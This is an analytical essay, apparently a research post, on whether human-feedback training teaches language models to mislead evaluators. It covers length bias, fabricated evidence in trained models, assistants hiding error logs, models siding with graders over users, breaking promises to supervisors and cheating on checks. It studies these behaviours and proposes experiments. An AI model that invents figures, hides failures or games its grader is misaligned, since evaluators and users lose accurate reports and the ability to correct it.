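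Lack of effort doesn't explain the result either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after the model was trained. They spent 558 seconds on the trained model's programs, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests.

On the reading questions, both versions of the model produced invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. Its arguments consistently supported its chosen answer, whereas the earlier version's sometimes supported one option and then the other. In one case, the trained version used made-up statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, and an evaluator gave those statistics as a reason to agree. Invented figures are easy to produce and look like support, so they serve as a cue much as length does, but they also add specific false claims, which padding may not.

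The programs, by contrast, succeeded because training produced code that passed evaluators' tests. Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while those from the untrained model usually failed the first. Running these tests is a real but weak check. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Training can therefore make answers to the same task harder to check.

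A control experiment suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Many evaluators chose "unsure" on the reading questions, because training had not improved the explanations.

The study compared models before and after training, so it shows what happens when a model adapts to a weak evaluator. It is good evidence that training can raise approval without raising correctness when evaluators have little time. It is weaker evidence on whether evaluators rely more on length when answers are harder to check, because the researchers did not give the same evaluators easier passages or more time, and did not pad or shorten the answers.

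### What the reading model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind the reading experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. Without the passage, they could not reward answers for being right about the story. The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens of passages that averaged around 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these fragments, it judged that 86 to 88% did not contain enough information to answer the question.

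A model in this position can do little except guess and argue well. In a rerun of the original study's code, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell slightly, as in that study.

They then switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and gave the full passage to both the model and the general reward model. They also had the model reason before it answered. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. To find out which change mattered, they kept the new model and prompts but hid the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from access to the passage.

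Wen and colleagues replied that they had left out the passage deliberately, because real evaluators can't check a long text in the time they have. This is a reasonable defence of withholding it from the reward model, but a weaker defence of hiding most of it from the model that had to answer, since developers would normally try to avoid training on questions that the model has no means of answering. The original paper also presented its setup as standard and mentioned neither restriction.

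The critique is limited because Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. The original evaluators did approve more wrong answers, whatever went wrong in training. The programming experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics did not retrain those models, and they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

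The rerun may be more useful than the original for the question of difficulty. It used the same kind of questions with and without the text needed to check the answers. With the text, training on the reward model's scores made the answers much more accurate. Without it, the scores still rose but accuracy hardly did. This is what one would expect if training makes answers more persuasive when correctness isn't rewarded. However, the researchers hid the text from both the model and the reward model, so they can't say which model's lack of the text mattered more. Hiding it only from the reward model would isolate the effect of harder checking, and measuring the length and style of the arguments would show which cues replaced correctness.

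Other evidence suggests that these bugs don't fully explain the broader finding. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test with a marketplace setting, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are true but create a false impression. Approval and misleading language therefore rose together in a different setting, and three of the four kinds are language that a reader would struggle to prove false. However, the study did not repeat the timed experiment or compare easy answers with hard ones.

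## What would connect length bias to the approval thesis

Training can raise approval without making answers more correct, and writing longer answers is one of the easiest ways for a model to gain approval. The approval thesis also concerns what happens as AI systems become more capable, and whether their developers can correct the problem in time.

### Four premises

The thesis draws on two essays, one by Paul Christiano and one by Cotra. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that machine learning will improve our ability to "get what we can measure", and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. A later reply, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, explains how this could happen. Easily measured goals are easier to optimise than others, and machine learning widens the difference, so a measure may keep improving long after it has stopped tracking what people want. The reply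 also raises three objections to this story but does not claim any is decisive. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) argues that building very powerful AI by training a single network on many kinds of task with human feedback would probably lead to AI takeover unless developers took specific precautions.

An evaluator's approval is a measure in Christiano's sense. For the approval thesis to hold, four things have to be true:

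1. Approval departs from quality, because some features raise an evaluator's opinion of an answer by more than they improve it.
2. The departure widens as answers get harder to check.
3. More capable optimizers exploit it more, because faking becomes cheaper than earning.
4. Developers' corrections do not keep pace.

The conclusion depends on all four conditions. For example, if greater capability reduces the effort needed for good work more than the effort needed to fake it, the incentive to fake will weaken as models improve. If corrections keep pace with faking, it may be common during training but rare in the products people use.

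### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of how approval and quality come apart. An assistant does some work, and the evaluator sees only part of it. Let s be everything that happened, G(s) how good it really was, and o the part that the evaluator sees. The evaluator considers each history s′ that could have produced o, gives it a probability B(s′ | o), and judges the work by the average:

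G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′).

The evaluator then chooses between two pieces of work by the logistic formula, with G_obs as the score. Standard RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything, so if the same work always looks the same to the evaluator and there are unlimited comparisons, it learns G_obs instead of G and favors the assistant whose work looks best to the evaluator.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can hide error messages, but a log with no error message could also mean that it never tried to install the software. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −7 and no attempt 0. If installation succeeds half the time, showing errors is worth 0.5 points on average and hiding them is worth −0.5. But an evaluator who thinks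 a log with no error message is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt values such a log at −3.5, so hiding errors looks worth 1.25 points on average. Hiding errors stops looking better only when the evaluator is more than 71% sure that such a log means a hidden failure. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the trained assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the point they had calculated.

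Their main theorem follows from some bookkeeping. Let J be the average true value of an assistant's work and J_obs its average apparent value. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the work, and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose no assistant is both the best and the best-looking. The best-looking assistant then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This means that the evaluator either overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which they call overjustification, or both.

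Overjustification is bad because evidence takes time to present and read. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an hour-long meeting on the details of last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In their second software example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. The assistant can turn on detailed logging to prove that the installation worked, but the evaluator would rather not read the long log this produces. An evaluator who suspects that the assistant skipped the installation whenever the log shows nothing will reward the long log anyway. But if the evaluator is too quick to assume success when the log shows nothing, the assistant will learn to skip the installation.

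The long log is an honest record of the work, so outputs can grow without deception when work is hard to check, even if the evaluator dislikes length. Longer answers on hard tasks are therefore compatible with the approval thesis, but they don't distinguish faking from honestly showing one's work at a length the evaluator dislikes.

The examples also show that an evaluator who sees very little won't necessarily reward deception. If the evaluator is suspicious enough of a silent log, the assistant has no reason to hide errors. How much an assistant gains by faking depends on both how much evaluators can't see and what they believe about it. The theorem compares assistants that have already reached the optimum, so it doesn't address how capable an assistant must be to get there or how much effort faking takes.

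### When faking is cheaper than earning

To add effort, let k_E be what it costs an optimizer to make an answer correct, and k_F what it costs to fake quality, for instance by padding. As before, d is the lead that a right answer gains in the evaluator's judgement and b is the lead that a better style gains. If approval grows in proportion to effort, faking is the cheaper way to gain it when

k_F / b < k_E / d, or equivalently b / d > k_F / k_E.

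The ratio b/d describes the evaluator. It rises as checking gets harder because d falls, even if the cue weight b stays the same. The ratio k_F/k_E describes the optimizer and depends on capability.

With b = 0.5, and with d at 2 for easy checking and 0.25 for hard checking, as in the earlier worked example, the costs might look like this:

| | Cost of correctness | Cost of padding | Correctness: cost per unit of approval | Padding: cost per unit of approval |
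|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Hard to check | 3 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Hard to check, more capable model | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

When answers are easy to check, a model needs less effort to earn approval with a correct answer than to get it by padding. When they are hard to check, padding takes a sixth of the effort of answering correctly. But the more capable model can produce a correct answer with a tenth of the effort that the less capable one needs, so for this model answering correctly again takes less effort than padding, even though the evaluator is no better at checking.

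Greater capability therefore doesn't automatically favour faking, and it may discourage padding. Even a weak model can add words with almost no effort, so greater capability can't reduce that effort much, but it can greatly reduce the effort needed to get the answer right. The approval thesis needs kinds of faking that weak models do badly and strong models do well. Suppose convincing invented evidence earns 1 unit of approval and takes 20 units of effort for the weaker model but 0.5 for the stronger one. The weaker model will pad instead, but for the stronger one, inventing evidence will take less effort than either padding or answering correctly.

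The inequality assumes a trade-off between correctness and padding, which arises when something is limited, such as the length of training or how far a model may drift from its starting point. Often there is no trade-off, since an answer can be both correct and padded, and training will then increase both.

Nor does training pay for effort in the way a tired student does. It makes some of the answers a model already gives more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be read off the answers, such as length, the change in its average level T after one training step is

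ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s is how much of the trait an answer has, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. A trait spreads if the answers that become more likely tend to have it, whether or not the reward has anything to do with the trait. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues rewarded only quality. A trait that merely went along with quality became more common. A trait that went with poor quality became rarer.

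Training cannot increase a trait that none of the model's answers have. A strategy is therefore harder to reinforce the more rarely the model produces it. Padding is easy to reinforce because every model's answers vary in length. A careful fabrication may be so rare in a weak model's answers that training never reinforces it.

### How much length bias can support

Length bias is good evidence that approval departs from quality. Experts gave higher marks to peer reviews that researchers had padded with uninformative text, and most early language-model judges preferred lists that repeated their items in different words. Scores from the newer reward models that mark down padded solutions also depart from quality when they penalise a correct answer for its length, although that penalty gives an optimizer no reason to pad.

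Whether the departure widens on hard answers depends on what "relying more" means. The comparison needs only b/d to rise, so even a fixed habit of favoring long answers is enough. It isn't enough if the evaluator becomes suspicious of long answers on difficult subjects, because b may then fall to zero or below.

Length bias provides almost no evidence about whether greater capability makes exploitation worse, because exploiting it takes no skill. Singhal and colleagues' small models learned to write more, and on technical questions, picking the longest of several answers sampled without RLHF worked about as well as RLHF. It would be more informative if stronger models gained more than weaker ones from the same evaluator's length bias, or if they stopped padding and found a more effective way to exploit the evaluator.

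The history of length bias may even count against the premise that corrections fall behind. Researchers noticed the bias, measured it and reduced it. Leaderboards now adjust for it, and the best reward models show only a small style gap. Some corrections went too far, but researchers still responded to the problem.

Someone who accepts the thesis can reply that developers found the length exploit quickly because words are easy to count, and that the exploits that survive are the ones nobody has thought to measure. This may well be true. Software security is similar, in that most bugs on public lists already have patches.

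But the reply only stops length bias from counting against the thesis. Suppose developers would have an 80% chance of bringing a flaw as visible as length under control if the thesis is true, and a 95% chance if corrections generally work. Seeing it brought under control then multiplies the odds of the thesis by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, which is weak evidence against it. If both chances are 95%, the observation is no evidence either way. Neither result supports the existence of hidden flaws, which would require separate evidence. For instance, experts with plenty of time could re-examine answers that ordinary evaluators had approved and count the errors that no known cue explains.

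### Models that side with their grader

Better evidence on capability comes from research on reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that, whether or not its developers want it. A reward-seeker can use the same general skill on a grader that rewards long answers and one that rewards bullet points, without having to discover each preference separately. This would make faking easier across many tasks at once.

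Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that pursues the grader's verdict behaves exactly like one that pursues the developer's goal whenever the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore created a conflict between what the grader and the users preferred. They trained two copies of a model, each on about 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in code and users who preferred single ones. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whether the model follows the grader's preferences or the users'.

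The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

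In a second experiment, the model had promised a supervisor something and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

Training that rewarded cheating on tests had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues found that it raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

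This is some of the strongest evidence for the capability premise, but it measures something slightly different. The late version of o3 was more capable and had also had more reinforcement learning, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Double quotation marks are no harder to type than single ones, so the coding results show whose preferences the model follows, but they do not test whether pleasing the grader was easier than doing good work. The promise experiment comes closer to testing this, because the model had to fail the task to be honest. But the model learned what the grader wanted from the invented documents, whereas in practice a model has to work out which errors its evaluator will miss in order to win approval it hasn't earned.

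Theoretical work suggests why more training might have this effect. Redwood Research proposes a "behavioral selection model", in which training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets it selected. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

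The hypothesis in *Physics of RL* is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and a toy model shows how this could happen. In any one training environment, the average reward is

pu + (1 − p)v,

where p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about its reward, u is the average reward of those attempts and v is that of the rest. If u is greater than v, training raises p. But if p starts very small, the model may learn the task itself before p has had time to grow, and the advantage disappears. With many environments, the outcome can change. If reasoning about reward carries over from one environment to the next and ordinary skills do not, every new environment pushes p up again, while the ordinary skills have to start from nothing. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate however rare it was at first.

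This argument depends largely on the assumption that reward-seeking carries over to new environments better than honest skills do. Arithmetic and careful reading are also useful in many environments, and a model that can predict exactly what its grader will reward usually still has to do the task. If honest skills carry over just as well, varied training won't necessarily favour faking.

Small models can also learn this sort of shortcut, for the reason the cost inequality suggests. Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time,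 so a model that is bad at the sums does better by copying suggestions that are right half the time. It would have much less to gain from copying if it could do the sums reliably.

The grader in that experiment had the right answers, so no evaluator was fooled. The experiment shows that a bad habit can spread even when the reward is correct, and that weakness at the task can be the cause. Some padding may arise in the same way.

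### Whether corrections keep pace

The newest models seem to cheat less than their rivals, at least on one test. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports that the security startup Gray Swan gave AI agents 25 scenarios in which they could pass a check without doing the work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, and models from several other developers cheated at least 10% of the time.

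Two of the leading developers' best models are near the bottom of this list, which would not be expected if capability led directly to more faking. Their developers had presumably worked on the problem, so the result is evidence that correction can reduce known kinds of cheating faster than growing capability increases them. The rates still matter in heavy use. An agent that met 50 such opportunities a day would cheat about twice a day at 4.1%, and about once every two and a half days at 0.8%. A benchmark can count only the cheating its designers know how to recognise.

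Højmark and colleagues explain why reward-seeking is harder to correct than length bias. Developers usually correct a misleading cue by adding training examples in which the cue conflicts with the real goal. That works for length, because they can add correct short answers and wrong long ones. But a reward-seeker that anticipates the new reward will give the answers it favours, so training won't penalise it. Models also don't always reveal what they are doing. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

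Capable models also get better at recognising tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so developers have to keep improving their tests to keep them equally realistic. Surprisingly, it also reports that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still informative.

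Lang and colleagues propose a different correction, which models what the evaluator could and couldn't see. In three of four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF taught the wrong behaviour, this taught the right behaviour. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices could not distinguish installing software honestly from installing it with errors hidden, so no amount of feedback would have helped. The method also requires knowing what the evaluator believes about everything they can't see, which nobody knows for a program with a hundred files.

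### Five tests

None of this connects length bias itself to the later premises. Five kinds of experiment could establish that connection or show that it is weak.

| Experiment | Expected if the approval thesis is right | Expected on a rival view |
|---|---|---|
| Pad answers that are easy and hard to check, using the same evaluators | Padding gains more, relative to correctness, when checking is hard | Evaluators become suspicious, so padding gains no more or loses ground |
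| Train models of increasing capability on one fixed reward | Approval outruns correctness by more in stronger models | Good work gets cheaper, so the gap narrows |
| Remove length bias from the reward | Wrong answers go on winning approval through another cue | False approval falls and stays down |
| Give evaluators more time or help | Stronger models require ever more of it | A fixed amount restores accuracy for all models |
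| Compare padding with other gaming | Models that pad more also cheat and flatter more | Padding is a separate habit |

### Crossing length with difficulty

In the simplest version of the first experiment, evaluators choose between a right answer and a wrong one. Researchers pad the wrong answer in half the pairs, and supply the official answer in half of each group to make checking easy. That gives four cells. The quantity of interest is how much padding raises the wrong answer's win rate when checking is hard, minus how much it does so when checking is easy:

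D = (p_hard,padded − p_hard,plain) − (p_easy,padded − p_easy,plain).

Each win rate p comes from n judgements, and its variance is at most 0.25/n, which occurs when p is 50%. D combines four of them, so its variance is at most 1/n and its standard error is at most 1/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points therefore requires

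n = (2.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 3,100

judgements in each cell, or about 12,500 in all. At three minutes each, that is more than 600 hours of human work. Looking for a 10-point difference would take a quarter as many. A simple comparison of padded and plain answers at one level of difficulty would need about 1,570 judgements in each of two cells to detect 5 points, so asking whether the effect of padding changes with difficulty costs four times as much as asking whether padding has an effect.

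Repeated judgements by the same person contain less information than the same number from different people. If each evaluator makes 20 judgements, and any two judgements by the same evaluator have a correlation of 0.05, the study needs nearly twice as many judgements. Having every evaluator work in all four cells avoids much of this loss, because an evaluator's general liking for long answers then cancels out.

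A positive D would support the thesis's claim that padding helps more when answers are hard to check, but it wouldn't show that evaluators give length more weight there. If the cue weight stays at 0.5 and d takes the values used above, padding raises the wrong answer's win rate by about 20 points when checking is hard and 4 when it is easy, so D is already 15 points. To find out whether the weight changes, researchers would need to convert the four win rates with the probit formulas. With 3,100 judgements per cell, they could detect a rise in the cue weight from 0.5 to about 0.7.

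Parts of this experiment already exist. Li, Liu and colleagues padded wrong answers for seven language-model judges, and the study of Taiwanese examination questions varied how hard answers were to check by withholding the official answers. Combining the two methods would be easy with language-model judges and reward models, and slow but feasible with people.

### A ladder of models under one reward

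In the second experiment, researchers would train models of several sizes from one family on the same prompts, with the same reward model and the same limit on drift. The reward model should be poor at checking the answers, but the researchers should know which are correct. They would then compare the rise in approval with the rise in correctness at each size.

If the approval thesis is right, stronger models may rely less on padding and still show a wider gap between approval and correctness, because they can fake good work in ways that weaker models cannot. A study that tracked only length might then record an improvement. If padding and the gap both shrink as models get stronger, that would favour the view that good work becomes easier to produce.

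None of the existing comparisons isolates the effect of a model's ability. Yin and colleagues kept the reward model fixed while changing the prompts, but their main runs used only one size of model. Højmark and colleagues followed one model through training, so its ability and its experience of being graded grew together. Gray Swan's benchmark compares models of very different strength, but their developers trained them in different ways and probably made different efforts to stop them cheating.

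### Taking length out of the reward

If length is the main reason evaluators approve wrong answers, training with a reward that ignores length should lower false approval. Suppose evaluators approve 40% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, and padding accounts for 10 of those 25 points. With the new reward, they should approve about 55% after training. If they still approve 65%, some other feature has made up the 10 points. Researchers could check for confident wording and invented figures or references, then ask new evaluators to judge versions with each of these removed.

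There is reason to expect other cues to replace length at least partly. Most of the corrections to reward models described earlier removed a preference for style without making the models better at recognising errors. A reward model that ignores length but still can't check a proof has to score it on some other feature. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators cited made-up statistics in a wrong answer as a reason to approve it, and a length correction would not remove those statistics. But other cues may be weaker than length or harder for training to find. If so, the correction would have a lasting benefit even though the reward model was no better at checking answers.

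The experiment has to measure approval by people, or by another evaluator that wasn't used in training. The reward model's own scores would only show that the correction worked as designed. The experiment should also include easy questions. If false approval persists only where answers are hard to check, that would link the failure to difficulty much more directly than the length bias does.

### More time and better tools

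On almost any view, evaluators with more time should approve fewer wrong answers. The approval thesis differs from other views on how much more time they need as models improve. In the earlier model, the variance of an evaluator's check was k/t after t minutes, where k depends on how hard the answer is to read. If a stronger model's wrong answers have twice the k, an evaluator needs twice as long to check them equally well. Corrections keep pace with stronger models if time and tools grow as fast as k.

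The experiment should vary both the evaluator's time, perhaps at three, ten and thirty minutes, and the strength of the model that wrote the answers. Researchers could then estimate how long evaluators need to bring the error rate down to, say, 20% for each model. The thesis would gain support if that time rose steeply with model capability. If the time stayed about the same, that would suggest the thesis leaves out how quickly checking improves, since evaluators can use stronger models too. For example, a tool that finds a bug in ten seconds may reduce errors more than an extra half-hour of reading.

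Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's rerun of the reading experiment is the closest existing result. When both the assistant and the reward model had the passage, approval and accuracy both rose, whereas without it only approval rose. This shows that access to the evidence can make a large difference, but the rerun used no human evaluators and did not compare weaker and stronger models. Lang and colleagues mention a cheaper design that developers might use in practice, which combines a few judgements based on full information with many based on partial information.

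### Does padding predict other gaming?

Some people treat length as a warning sign because they think a model that pads its answers will also cheat in ways that are harder to see. Researchers could check whether padding correlates with flattery, cheating on tests and false claims of success across many models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, they would need about 29 models, and for a correlation of 0.3, about 85. Models from one developer share data and methods, so the actual number would be higher. A better test would be an experiment in which researchers train one copy of a model to pad and another to be concise, with equally correct answers, and then give both the opportunity to cheat.

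Related experiments suggest that gaming graders carries over to some situations but not others. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most easily cheated training tasks they could find. The model then cheated on other graded tasks too. On requests that didn't involve grading, such as a user asking for help with a terrorist plot, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. If padding works the same way, it might predict other attempts to please a grader, but not how a model behaves when it thinks it isn't being graded.

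Training a model in good habits can also improve its behavior more broadly. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness about reasoning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered areas such as deception, flattery and cheating. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on cheating. However, these traits were broad, and a model could learn to write shorter answers without becoming more honest.

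In the most relevant result so far, after gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat on tests, its choice between equally good ways of writing code depended much more on what it believed the grader liked. A preference for a particular style can therefore be a symptom of reward-seeking. Researchers could use the same method to test whether padding is such a symptom, by giving one copy of a model the belief that the grader prefers long answers and users prefer short ones, and giving another copy the opposite belief. The two copies should write about the same amount if the model pads out of habit, but different amounts if it pads to please its grader.
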